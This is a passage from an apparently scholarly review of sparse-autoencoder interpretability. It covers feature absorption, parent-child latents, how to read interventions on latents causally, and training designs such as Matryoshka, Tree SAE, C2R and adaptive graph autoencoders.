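| "dog" | 1 | both children | either of the above | 2 or −1 |
| "London" | 0 | uppercase L | both 0 | 0 |

The first row is the strict view, under which nobody can change the parent while its children stay fixed. The fourth row is the amended rule, which lets the children change without specifying how. The second and third rows specify how they change.

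The framework also supports Woodward's answer about idle parents. Equations matter only for combinations of values that the constraints allow, and for those, $2G$ and $2(U + W)$ give the same result. Beckers and colleagues make the same observation about a person's weight in pounds and in kilograms. It does not matter whether an equation that uses one also mentions the other.

Constraints can describe absorption too. We can treat the absorbing encoder's two formulas, $\max(0, p - c)$ for the parent latent and $\max(0, c)$ for the child latent, as constraints, and let the network's earlier layers determine the amounts $p$ and $c$ of the two directions. Suppose both amounts are 1, so that only the child latent fires. A researcher who wants to set the parent latent to 1 has to disconnect one of the two amounts:

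- Disconnecting $p$ raises it to 2, and both latents fire.
- Disconnecting $c$ lowers it to 0, so the parent latent fires and the child latent turns off.

The first intervention adds more of the general feature to the vector, while the second removes the specific one. They could easily have opposite effects on the output, even though both set the parent latent to 1.

The framework is limited because it either allows or forbids each combination. Beckers and colleagues would like to extend it to approximate relations. This would help with real latents, whose nesting usually has exceptions that a strict constraint would forbid.

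### What a feature graph would have to include

A standard feature graph has nodes, arrows and usually one number per arrow. None of these proposals can work with that information alone.

| Proposal | What the analyst has to add | Example for the L family |
|---|---|---|
| Woodward's amended rule | which nodes depend on each other by definition | "starts with L" is defined by its two forms |
| Woodward's uniform-effect requirement | the effect of each way of changing the parent, and how much variation is acceptable | +2 through uppercase, −1 through lowercase |
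| Reporting ambiguous effects | the range of effects, or a weight for each way of changing the parent | from −1 to 2, or 1.7 if 90 percent are uppercase |
| Models with constraints | the allowed combinations, and the variables to disconnect in each intervention | three allowed combinations, with "uppercase L" disconnected |

A feature graph could easily use bold arrows for links that hold by definition and ordinary arrows for causes, as Spirtes and Scheines do. Listing the possible interventions is harder in large families. If a parent has ten mutually exclusive children, there are ten ways to turn it on, each with its own effect on every later node.

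Existing measurements would also need a different description. Ablating a parent latent leaves its children's coefficients unchanged. If the nodes stand for concepts, the ablation therefore holds fixed the variables that Woodward says should be free to change. The number on the parent's arrow then measures what the parent latent's direction adds while the children's directions stay in place. That number could be close to zero even if the network treats L words very differently from other words.

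The list of nodes that depend on each other by definition may be the hardest item to supply, because nested firing is a poor guide to which nodes belong on it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found narrow latents nested under very broad ones, but most of the narrow latents were not special cases of the broad ones. The amended rule does not exempt such pairs, so a researcher testing the narrow latent should hold the broad one fixed like any other variable.

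## The view that features are coefficients that can be set independently

A third answer to the puzzle is that the variables in a feature graph are the coefficients themselves. On this view, researchers can set the coefficients in any combination, and only the labels overlap. The view is based on the fact that ablating one latent doesn't change any other coefficient in the same autoencoder.

The argument needs nothing but the decoder. If the encoder has returned the coefficients $z_i$ and a researcher wants some other list $z'_i$, she changes the activation vector to

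$$x' = x + \sum_i (z'_i - z_i)\, d_i .$$

Every list of coefficients gives a vector, including one with "short" at 5 and "starts with S" at 0. In the L family, all eight on/off combinations become available, so each latent can change while the other two stay fixed. Kroedel's argument about the jade detector therefore doesn't apply. The view also meets Halpern and Hitchcock's requirement that an equation give a value for every combination. No word could turn "uppercase L" on and leave "starts with L" off, but a researcher can write that combination into the vector and run the remaining layers to get the value.

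Interpretability researchers seldom argue for this position, but much of their practice relies on it. For example, the circuit-tracer library lets users set features to "arbitrary values", according to its PyPI page. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), on robot-control models, multiplies a few chosen coefficients by a factor and leaves the others unchanged, to edit the chosen ones "without disturbing the rest of the hidden state".

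*Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical work on matching networks to simpler causal models, gives the most exact version of the idea. It defines modular features as variables that meet two conditions. First, they form an intervention algebra, which means that setting two different variables has the same result in either order, and setting the same variable twice has the same result as making only the later setting. Second, a bijection maps the network's activations to the variables' values, so each activation vector corresponds to exactly one list of values and vice versa.

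Written coefficients meet the first condition but not the second. A dictionary with more latents than the vector has entries can't be bijective, although the survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) counts sparse autoencoders among the bijective methods. Suppose a third decoder direction lies halfway between two perpendicular ones, so that $d_3 = (d_1 + d_2)/\sqrt{2}$. A researcher can set the coefficients to $(1, 1, 0)$ or $(0, 0, \sqrt{2})$, but both lists write the same vector, so the choice makes no difference to the network and no experiment on later layers could tell them apart.

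The view also has experimental support. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain to find the latent whose coefficient best tracked each concept. They wrote their interventions on these latents in Pearl's notation for setting a variable. They then set two latents at once and measured the change in a probe's log-odds for a concept at the final layer. The sum of the two interventions' separate effects predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1, so setting one latent hardly altered the effect of setting the other.

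The same latents were much less selective. On average, a latent affected its own concept between 0.25 and 0.84 times as much as it affected the other concepts combined, depending on the model and autoencoder. This doesn't count against the view, since one variable may have many effects. A bigger limitation is that tense and sentiment are not parent and child, so the experiment did not test any combination that the labels forbid.

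### When a latent leaves the range that earned its label

One objection is that a node's label no longer applies when the node is in a forbidden combination. The "short" latent got its label from text containing the whole word, including its initial S. Later layers may not treat "short" at 5 and "starts with S" at 0 as the word without its first letter.

Labels can fail even when a researcher changes only one latent. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) added different multiples of single decoder directions to the activations of small chat models. One latent in Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct had the label "AI self-disclaimer" because of the text that activated it most strongly. When asked about itself, the unmodified model gave a disclaimer in 87.5 percent of its answers. At a multiple of 500 the model began to talk like a contemplative philosopher,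 and at 1,000 it gave no disclaimers, although the label implies that adding the direction should keep the rate high.

Only a minority of the philosopher's answers were fully coherent. But in Gemma-2-2B, subtracting 200 times a latent's direction replaced the disclaimers with a collective "we", and the text stayed coherent by every measure used. Both changes were large, at about a third of the length of a typical activation vector in Qwen and a quarter in Gemma.

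Suppressing several latents together can have effects that suppressing any one of them does not. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen took three Qwen latents with labels about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left a soup recipe and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three filled the instructions with placeholder text. A strict detector flagged placeholder text in 7 of 72 completions, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers pushed equally hard in random directions. Mueller and colleagues found additive effects, but they measured a probe's response to pairs of latents rather than the text the model wrote, so the two results don't contradict each other.

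A defender of the view can drop a latent's label and still treat the latent as a causal variable. When a geneticist activates two genes that are never active together in nature, they are still the same genes. Similarly, a latent has the same decoder direction whether its activation is 0, 5 or 500, and its causal role is whatever happens when the activation along that direction changes. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) says of current practice that "discovery is observational, yet use is interventional". *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) likewise distinguishes what a feature appears to represent from how a change to it spreads through the model.

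This reply seems right about causation, but it gives up much of what researchers want from a feature graph. They want to know whether the model answers S because it has represented the word as starting with S. An arrow from latent 6,510 to the output shows this only if the latent still represents its concept at the values used in the test.

### Writing the same direction twice

Absorption raises a different difficulty. An absorbing encoder normally represents the word "short" with the "short" latent on and the "starts with S" latent off, even though the word starts with S. It is therefore unusual for both latents to be on.

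Let $f_0$ and $f_1$ again be the perpendicular directions of the general and specific features, both of length 1. In the proof that Chanin and colleagues published, the parent latent writes $f_0$, and a child latent that has absorbed a fraction $\delta$ of it writes $f_1 + \delta f_0$. Setting both coefficients to 1 gives

$$1 \cdot f_0 + 1 \cdot (f_1 + \delta f_0) = (1 + \delta) f_0 + f_1 .$$

With full absorption, $\delta = 1$ and the result is $2f_0 + f_1$. The vector for the ordinary word is $f_0 + f_1$, so the researcher has added the parent direction twice. The result is about 58 percent longer than the ordinary vector and points in a somewhat different direction.

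The two features look quite different in a dictionary without absorption. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) compares a dictionary that keeps the general and specific features separate with one that merges them wherever they occur together. The features' total contribution to the vector is the same in both dictionaries, so we can translate between the two.

| Vector | Parent and child coefficients, separate latents | Parent and child coefficients, full absorption |
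|---|---|---|
| $f_0$ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| $f_0 + f_1$ | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| $2f_0 + f_1$ | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
| $f_1$ | 0, 1 | −1, 1 |

The last row is the one that actually represents "short" without an initial S. In the absorbing dictionary, a researcher can produce it only by giving the parent latent a negative coefficient. The decoder accepts negative coefficients, but the encoder never outputs them. The encoder gives the same output, 0 for the parent and 1 for the child, for both $f_1$ ("short" without its S) and $f_0 + f_1$ ("short" with its S).

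The encoder's inability to output negative coefficients also matters in practice. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) examines a vector that makes a model more willing to accept correction, built from the difference between two sets of prompts. Of the latents that fired on either set, 51.2 percent fired more strongly on the prompts the vector was meant to counteract. Representing the vector can therefore require negative coefficients for many latents, but the encoder sets those coefficients to 0.

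Sharing a direction doesn't by itself take away the researcher's freedom. If $p$ and $c$ are the amounts of $f_0$ and $f_1$ in the vector, then

$$p = z_{\text{parent}} + \delta z_{\text{child}}, \qquad c = z_{\text{child}} .$$

An experimenter can produce any amounts $p$ of the parent's direction $f_0$ and $c$ of the child's direction $f_1$ by setting the child latent to $c$ and the parent latent to $p - \delta c$, where $\delta$ is the amount of $f_0$ in the child latent's direction. But she has to decide what to hold fixed. Suppose the vector starts as $f_0$ and she turns on a fully absorbing child latent ($\delta = 1$). If she holds the parent latent's coefficient at 1, she gets $2f_0 + f_1$. If she holds the amount of $f_0$ at 1, the parent latent's coefficient has to fall to 0, and she gets $f_0 + f_1$. Both experiments are legitimate, but they measure different effects, so the choice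 between them can change the numbers on a graph's edges.

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, ask for more than freedom to choose numbers. They want a change to one feature to leave the influence of the others alone, and they argue that this requires decoder directions to be almost perpendicular. In their analysis, raising latent $j$ by an amount $a$ changes the value read for latent $k$ by

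$$a\,(d_k \cdot d_j).$$

They show that the resulting mismatch in the model's output has an upper bound that grows with the squares of these products. If the decoder directions of a parent and a fully absorbing child both have length 1, their product is about 0.71, so the interference would be severe.

However, this analysis assumes that encoders read each latent along its own decoder direction, which trained encoders need not do. The absorbing encoder reads the parent along $f_0 - f_1$, which is perpendicular to the child's decoder direction, $f_0 + f_1$, so raising the child doesn't change the parent's reading. *Tree SAE* (2026) derives a similar result for the child, whose encoder direction is nearly perpendicular to the parent's decoder direction. An encoder can do this for a pair of latents, but not for a whole dictionary with more latents than the vector has entries, because the encoder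 directions can't all be perpendicular to every decoder direction but their own.

### Written values and read values

The last objection concerns this gap between the decoder and the encoder. A written value is the coefficient that a researcher puts into the decoder, and a read value is the one that the encoder returns for the resulting vector. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the encoder as a detector and the decoder as generative. According to *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a decoder direction can match a true feature even if the encoder never activates the latent when that feature is present. A researcher can write a value for such a latent, but the encoder would never return it.

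With a TopK encoder, read values depend on one another by definition. Suppose $k$ is 2 and three latents have these scores before and after a small change to the vector:

| Latent | Score before | Coefficient before | Score after | Coefficient after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| C | 3.9 | 0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

B's coefficient falls from 4 to 0, although its own score has not changed, because the encoder keeps only the two highest scores and C now has one of them. Nothing in the network made C suppress B. A researcher could still set all three latents to positive values.

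A defender can reply that the encoder is not part of the language model. Once a researcher has written a vector, the later layers work on that vector, and nobody needs to encode it again. This is a good reply for a single layer, but a graph usually has several. A latent in a middle layer has both a value read with the encoder, as an effect of earlier latents, and a written value, as a cause of later ones.

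### Li's study of the next layer

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how much this matters using pairs of autoencoders at successive layers of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, two very small language models. Five public pairs used TopK and one used ReLU, and Li trained more TopK pairs for comparison. At 512 positions in ordinary text, Li took each latent that fired at the earlier layer, multiplied its coefficient by 0, 0.5 or 0.9, and reran the model to see how the coefficients changed at the next layer.

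In the public TopK pairs, zeroing one latent changed which latents fired at the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. Even reducing it by a tenth did so in 19 to 25 percent, because some latent nearly always scores just below the cutoff. When the set of firing latents changed, those that entered or left it accounted for 73 to 84 percent of the squared change in the coefficients.

An ordinary attribution graph misses much of this. It uses derivatives to predict how each score will change, but applies the predictions only to latents that were already firing. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted change to every score and applies the TopK rule again. It is named for a latent's margin, the distance its score must move before the latent enters or leaves the firing set. The table gives the median prediction error after zeroing one latent, where 0 is a perfect prediction and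 1 is as bad as predicting no change.

| Pair at layers 3 and 4 | Keeping the original set | Applying the rule again |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, Pythia-70M | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| TopK, Pythia-70M trained on deduplicated text | 0.794 | 0.128 |
| ReLU, Pythia-70M trained on deduplicated text | 0.075 | 0.022 |

The bottom two rows come from the same model and layers, so the difference comes much more from the autoencoder than from the network. With ReLU, an ablation still made some latent start or stop firing in 69 percent of cases, but those latents accounted for only 5 percent of the squared change. A ReLU coefficient rises gradually from zero, whereas a TopK coefficient jumps from zero to about the cutoff.

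Li also tried updating every score but comparing it with the old cutoff, which treats each latent as if it had its own fixed threshold. With errors averaged differently, this time over all three intervention sizes, the median error on the first pair was 0.516, against 0.033 for the margin graph. Most of the improvement therefore came from updating the cutoff as well, so that the latents compete again.

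The set of latents that fire also differs between training runs. Li trained autoencoders from different random seeds and expressed the latents of one as combinations of the latents of another. These combinations reconstructed 85 percent of a graph's squared size when they could include all of the second autoencoder's latents, but 47 percent when they were limited to those that fired. Adding back the tenth of its silent latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73 percent of the drop. A small difference in scores can therefore determine whether a latent appears as a node.

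In Li's test on subject-verb agreement, the margin graph's better predictions of coefficients gave worse predictions of the model's behavior. Li wrote each graph's predicted coefficients into layer 4 and ran the rest of the model. The mean error in the model's preference for the correct verb was 0.285 with the margin graph's coefficients and 0.146 with the ordinary graph's. Predicting no change would have given an error of 0.237.

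The reconstruction error explains this result. When one latent replaces another, the decoder removes one direction and adds another, both at about the size of the cutoff. In the TopK pairs, this decoded change was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real change in the activation vector. The reconstruction error normally changes at the same time and cancels the excess, but Li's test kept the old error, so the excess remained. The result comes from one task and one pair of autoencoders, so it may not hold as strongly elsewhere.

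Longer chains have the same problem. When Li predicted the coefficients at a middle layer, decoded them and used the result to predict a third layer, the error was 0.884 for the ordinary graph and 0.999 for the margin graph. Following the activation vector through both steps without decoding gave an error of 0.053.

### Free settings within one layer

Causal models usually assume that setting a variable to the value it was going to take anyway changes nothing. Li's results suggest that read coefficients don't have this property on their own. If a researcher writes in the new coefficients after an earlier intervention but keeps the old reconstruction error, the resulting vector differs from the one the network would have reached. Error nodes, which Marks and colleagues include in their graphs, can restore the property, but only if the researcher also updates the error.

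Coefficients are independent only within one layer, and only as values that a researcher writes in. A researcher who holds the reconstruction error fixed can set any of these coefficients without changing the others, which is all that independent fixability literally requires. But an encoder run on the edited activation may return different coefficients from the ones the researcher set, and the amounts of the underlying features may also change.

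An experimenter who can set every combination must still decide which ones to use. Asiaee (2026) argues in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that a causal score for a network is an average over a stated set of inputs and distribution of interventions. Swapping each variable with probability 0.1 tests a different claim from swapping each with probability 0.5. For a parent and a fully absorbing child, switching each latent on or off by a separate coin toss would turn both on in a quarter of the runs. Those runs would add the parent direction twice, even if no word ever produced that vector.

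## The view that better training can remove the overlap

Some interpretability researchers would change the dictionary instead of the rules for testing it. They think the training objective causes splitting and absorption, and that a better one would produce latents that match their labels. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) call the problems "artifacts of myopic training objectives" rather than fundamental limits of the method.

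Proponents of this view argue that absorption occurs because it uses fewer latents, which helps only with the autoencoder's objective and has nothing to do with how the language model works. If training stopped rewarding the use of fewer latents, the parent latent could fire on all of its cases.

### Nested reconstruction losses

Bussmann and colleagues named their design the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, after Russian nesting dolls. Its latents have a fixed order, and the first ones must be able to reconstruct the input without the rest. The version for Gemma-2-2B has 65,536 latents in five nested groups: the first 2,048, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720, and all of them. A training step works as follows:

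1. The encoder computes every coefficient once. It keeps the largest coefficients across a whole batch of inputs, so some tokens can have more firing latents than others.
2. The decoder produces five reconstructions, one from each group, ignoring the latents outside that group.
3. Training adds up the five squared errors and adjusts the weights to reduce the total.

If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of group sizes, the loss is

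$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| x - \Big( \sum_{i \le m} z_i d_i + b_{\text{dec}} \Big) \Big\|_2^2 + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where the last term is a standard addition that revives latents which have stopped firing.

To see how this discourages absorption, suppose the parent latent is in the first group and the child latent is only in the last. The input is $f_0 + f_1$, the sum of the parent's and child's perpendicular directions. If the parent latent fires, the first group misses only $f_1$, so its squared error is 1. If the child latent has absorbed the parent, the parent latent doesn't fire, so the first group misses both directions and its error is 2. The full dictionary reconstructs the input perfectly in both cases. Absorption therefore saves only one latent, but adds 1 to the error of each of the four groups here that contain the parent but not the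 child.

This protection depends on where the parent and child latents are in the order. If both are among the first 2,048, every group contains both and the old incentive remains. In a toy experiment, Bussmann and colleagues drew the group sizes at random for each batch, so a boundary could fall between any two latents. On Gemma-2-2B, however, fixed sizes scored slightly better than random ones.

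The toy version also had an ordinary sparsity penalty in every group, which makes a little absorption worthwhile. With two groups, a child latent that takes over a fraction $\delta$ of the parent's direction gives a total loss of

$$(1 + \delta^2) + \lambda\big[\,2(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}\,\big].$$

For a small penalty $\lambda$, this is lowest when $\delta \approx \lambda$, which may be why the learned directions in the toy experiment still overlapped slightly. Otherwise the method worked. The Matryoshka autoencoder's parent latents kept firing when their children appeared, whereas those of an ordinary autoencoder stopped firing.

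Bussmann and colleagues found the same contrast in a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary autoencoder with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate latent did so instead. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents also had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", but its latent for female names still fired on both.

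The dictionaries compared for Gemma-2-2B were trained on the same data in the same order, with an average of 40 latents firing per token. The absorption rate on the first-letter test was 0.05 for the Matryoshka dictionary and 0.49 for a similar ordinary one. The Matryoshka dictionary needed one latent per letter on average, and the ordinary one needed three. However, the Matryoshka dictionary explained 70 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 72 percent for the ordinary one, and took about 50 percent longer to train. The two differed mainly in their training loss, so this is strong evidence that the loss causes most of the absorption that the test detects.

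### Three designs from 2026

*Tree SAE* keeps the nested losses and adds a rule about firing. It arranges the latents in layers, and a latent in a later layer can have one parent in an earlier layer. If the encoder gives the child a coefficient $z_c$, its final coefficient is

$$z_c^* = \begin{cases} z_c & \text{if the parent fires} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The loss again adds up squared errors, one for each layer combined with all earlier layers. During training, the method periodically moves children that have stopped firing to parents whose inputs have a large accumulated error.

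*Tree SAE* also argues that nested firing does not show that two latents are parent and child. For example, a latent for times, such as "today" and "morning", fired weakly on almost every input where a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" fired. The paper therefore adds a second condition, that both decoder directions resemble the direction a probe finds for the child's concept. In tests on GPT-2 small, the tree design showed about as little feature absorption as Matryoshka autoencoders and found many more pairs that met both conditions.

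Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, attribute absorption to penalties computed on one input at a time. Their remedy, cross-sample consistency regularization, is computed from a latent's coefficients across a whole batch. Suppose a batch has 20 inputs with only the parent feature and 5 with both features. The table compares two ways of calculating the penalty on the parent and child latents.

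| Cost | Separate latents | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all coefficients | 25 + 5 = 30 | 20 + 7.1 = 27.1 |
| Sum of the two latents' norms over the batch | 5 + 2.24 = 7.24 | 4.47 + 3.16 = 7.63 |

A latent's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients. The usual penalty favors absorption, but the sum of norms favors separate latents. Applied to every pair, however, a penalty on norms would also push unrelated features together. Jin and colleagues therefore pair each latent $i$ only with the latent $j(i)$ whose decoder direction is most similar, and weight the pair by the square of that similarity. With $N$ latents, the extra loss is

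$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C2R}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \rho_i^2 \big( \|Z_i\|_2 + \|Z_{j(i)}\|_2 \big),$$

where $Z_i$ lists latent $i$'s coefficients over the batch and $\rho_i$ is the cosine similarity, or 0 if that is negative. Perpendicular latents cost nothing. For a parent and a fully absorbing child, $\rho^2$ is 0.5.

The norms alone do not always discourage absorption. In the example, they are lowest when the child has absorbed a third of the parent's direction, so only the similarity weight discourages smaller amounts of absorption. Jin and colleagues found that the condition under which the norms do discourage absorption held for 88.1 percent of the absorbing pairs in their dictionaries.

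Over five training runs on Gemma-2-2B with about 100 latents firing per token, their method reduced the average absorption rate from 0.191 to 0.066 without making the reconstructions worse. They describe this as the best result in the comparison, but their figures show a lower rate for Matryoshka autoencoders, 0.036, with slightly worse reconstructions. On Llama-3-8B, the rate fell from 0.147 to 0.041. An ordinary dictionary for Qwen3-8B had a rate of only 0.007, so there was little absorption to remove.

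A tree allows each child only one parent, although "London" both starts with L and names a city. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, allow any number of parents. Their adaptive graph autoencoder alternates between finding parents and retraining the dictionary. It accepts a set of parents for a latent under three conditions:

- All the parents fire on most of the inputs where the child fires.
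- Together they match the child's contribution to the activation vector better than any smaller set, or any other set of the same size.
- The child still improves the reconstruction when the parents are already there.

Training then minimizes the reconstruction error plus a structural loss that rewards the dictionary for meeting these conditions. A further step removes absorbed directions. It writes the child's decoder direction as $d_c = \sum_p \delta_p d_p + r_c$, where $r_c$ is the part that the parents do not supply, and uses the identity

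$$z_c d_c + \sum_p z_p d_p = z_c r_c + \sum_p (z_p + \delta_p z_c)\, d_p .$$

Both sides are the same vector, but on the right the parents' coefficients are larger and the child contributes only what is specific to it. The method then searches for parents again and repeats the cycle until little changes.

Shen and colleagues compared the designs on Gemma-2-2B. They also gave a language model descriptions of the latents and asked it whether each proposed parent-child pair made sense as a general concept and a more specific one.

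| Design | Latents firing per token | Absorption | Variance explained | Single-parent pairs judged sensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 | 51.4% | 66.8% | 69% |
| Matryoshka | 50 | 12.7% | 68.0% | 30% |
| Tree | 41 | 5.1% | 66.3% | 23% |
| Adaptive graph | 50 | 9.2% | 67.0% | 77% |

All three structured designs greatly reduced absorption, and the design with the least absorption had the fewest sensible pairs. The last column partly reflects how the researchers found the pairs. They searched the same range of parent sets for the ordinary dictionary as for their own, but used a simpler measure of overlapping activity for the Matryoshka dictionary. They attribute some of the tree design's low absorption to its having fewer firing latents. This is doubtful, because fewer firing latents went with more absorption in the ordinary dictionaries that Chanin and colleagues tested.

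In the adaptive graph, 24 percent of the latents with a parent had more than one. The method found the right parents for every feature in a toy problem with 24 features, a third of which had two parents. An ordinary autoencoder also recovered all 24 features, although it cannot identify which are parents. A hierarchy and a sparsity penalty can therefore produce absorption, but they do not always do so.

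### Errors that remain

Even a dictionary without absorption may not be the right one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units "canonical" if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members do not break down into smaller ones). In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, they tested for completeness and atomicity.

To test whether a dictionary was complete, they moved latents between dictionaries of different widths for GPT-2 small, a technique they call stitching. They added latents one at a time from a dictionary of 1,536 to one of 768. A latent usually improved the reconstruction if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary, because it added information that dictionary lacked. More similar latents usually made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information already there, and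 they helped only when they replaced their counterparts. According to Bussmann and colleagues, only about a third of the latents in a dictionary of twice the width represent new concepts.

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE rewrites each direction as a sum of a few others. It decomposed a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Many of the parts resembled latents from smaller dictionaries. The sparsity objective explains why a wide dictionary would combine them. A dictionary with three color latents and three shape latents uses two latents to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with one latent for each of the nine combinations uses only one.

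Better training addresses part of this criticism. Bussmann and colleagues report that Matryoshka latents are less similar to one another than ordinary latents are, and that they show less composition on the meta-SAE test. But the researcher still chooses the group sizes, and so determines which concepts have to be general enough for the first group.

Matryoshka training also does not guarantee the same useful features from one run to the next, according to Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained dictionaries of about 65,000 latents in seven successive rounds. After each round, they took the most general latents and kept the smallest set that accounted for 90 percent of that group's measured influence on next-word prediction. They carried only the encoder directions of that set into the next round. The sets from the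 last two rounds had 197 latents in common. This core is small, though the procedure also discards stable latents that have little influence.

Leask and colleagues advise choosing a width to suit the task. This is compatible with using a causal graph, because Woodward already defines direct causes relative to a set of variables. But it means that a researcher cannot defend a graph's nodes by saying that training discovered the network's one true list of features.

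Narrow dictionaries are also prone to hedging, the merging of features that tend to occur together. Shen and colleagues list it among the errors that arise because sparse reconstruction does not settle how to divide meaning between latents. Suppose a dictionary has only one latent for a parent and child, and that 20 percent of inputs contain $f_0$ alone and 5 percent contain $f_0 + f_1$. If the latent's direction is at an angle $\theta$ from $f_0$ towards $f_1$, the average squared error is

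$$0.20 \sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

If the parent latent points exactly along $f_0$, the error is 0.050. Tilting it about 13 degrees toward the child's direction gives the lowest error, 0.038. The parent latent then adds some of the child's direction even on inputs without the child, which is the reverse of absorption.

Matryoshka training is vulnerable to this problem because it deliberately includes narrow dictionaries. If one group contains only the parent latent and a second contains both latents, minimizing the sum of their errors, with no sparsity penalty, tilts the parent latent about 7 degrees toward the child's direction. The second group's loss reduces the tilt but doesn't remove it. The nested loss that discourages the child latent from writing the parent's direction therefore also pushes the parent latent to write some of the child's direction.

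*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, a toy study from September 2026, raises a more basic doubt about whether training reaches the solutions that the theory describes. The study used 256 known features in 64 dimensions and varied how many of them formed nested pairs. None of 200 ordinary autoencoders recovered the full set of features or merged two features into one latent, although merging is in theory the best solution for a single nested pair. The reconstructions were nearly perfect, but the cosine similarity between a typical feature and its closest latent was only 0.47 to 0.73, far below the required 0.95. The share of latents firing was also 10 to 28 times the share of features present. Longer training did not help in the setting where the study tried it, and 3,300 further runs with a more usual training method produced no recoveries or merges.

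The study does not show that hierarchy caused the failure, because training failed just as badly when no features were nested. It also did not test any of the newer designs. But its conditions were much more crowded than those in which Matryoshka training succeeded. It used four times as many features as dimensions, and about eight features were present at once when none were nested. The Matryoshka toy model had as many dimensions as latents and averaged just over one feature at a time. Language models probably represent far more features than they have dimensions, so success in an uncrowded toy model is weak evidence that the same method recovers a language model's true features.

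### Curing absorption restores nesting

If training succeeds completely, the "starts with S" latent fires on every S word, including "short", where the "short" latent also fires. One combination is still forbidden, but it is now the child ("short") firing without its parent ("starts with S"), rather than both firing together.

Training that removes absorption makes a whole family of features worse by the strict view's standard. If "uppercase L" and "lowercase L" have both absorbed "starts with L", they behave like an ordinary split, and each can vary while the other is off. Once the absorption is gone, the parent fires whenever either child does. As with the jade detector, no variable can then change while the other two stay fixed. Someone who insists that variables be independently fixable and reads the coefficients from text should therefore prefer the split dictionary.

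Better training still fixes several problems. When the "starts with S" latent is inactive, the word now does not start with S, so the label is accurate. Turning on both latents no longer writes the parent's direction twice, and turning off the parent leaves the child's own direction, $f_1$, without needing a negative coefficient.

The parent latents may also become better tools for experiments. Shen and colleagues measured how the leading latent for each of the 26 letters affected the model's score for that letter. Ablating the latent lowered the score by 3.91 on average in their dictionary, compared with 3.23 in an ordinary one. Adding it raised the score by 4.79, compared with 4.22, so more of the letter's influence went through a single latent in their dictionary.

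Training cannot produce a word that is "short" but does not start with S. Retraining could allow the combination that was previously forbidden because only the encoder had ruled it out, but the meanings of the labels rule out this new one. The philosophers' dispute therefore applies more directly to the latents fixed by retraining than to the absorbed ones, whose behavior contradicted their labels.

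The tree design builds the dependence into the encoder. If a researcher turns off the parent on "short" and leaves the child's coefficient alone, $f_1$ remains. If she then applies the firing rule again, the child also turns off and neither direction remains. The first intervention holds the child fixed, as the strict view requires, while the second lets it change with the parent, as Woodward's amended rule allows. The design does not determine which result is the parent's effect.

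The tree design can also create dependence between latents whose concepts are independent. The language model in Shen and colleagues' comparison judged only 23 percent of the design's parent-child pairs to be sensible. In many of the other pairs, the child concept can occur without the parent concept, but the firing rule stops the child latent from firing without the parent latent.

A child latent with several parents can have almost no independence from them. One latent in the adaptive graph fires on references to appellants (people who appeal against a court's decision). Its three parents respond to the language of appeals, to forms of the words "appeal" and "appellant", and to the parties in a lawsuit. All three parents fired at 442 of the 484 positions where the child fired, and the child fired at 442 of the 448 positions where all three parents fired. If there were no exceptions in either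 direction, fixing whether each parent fires would also fix whether the child does, and only 8 of the 16 on/off combinations could occur. The child's coefficient could still vary in size, but in a graph that recorded only firing, the child would be a fourth variable determined by the other three.

Training could remove some overlaps by replacing the child with a feature that is not a subcase. Instead of "uppercase L", a dictionary could have a latent for "starts with a capital letter" and use it with every letter. That latent and "starts with L" can be set independently, since "dog", "Dog", "lamp" and "London" cover all four combinations. Separate latents for colors and shapes have the same advantage over a latent for "blue square". Methods that reduce composition may therefore produce better variables for a causal graph than methods that only reduce absorption.

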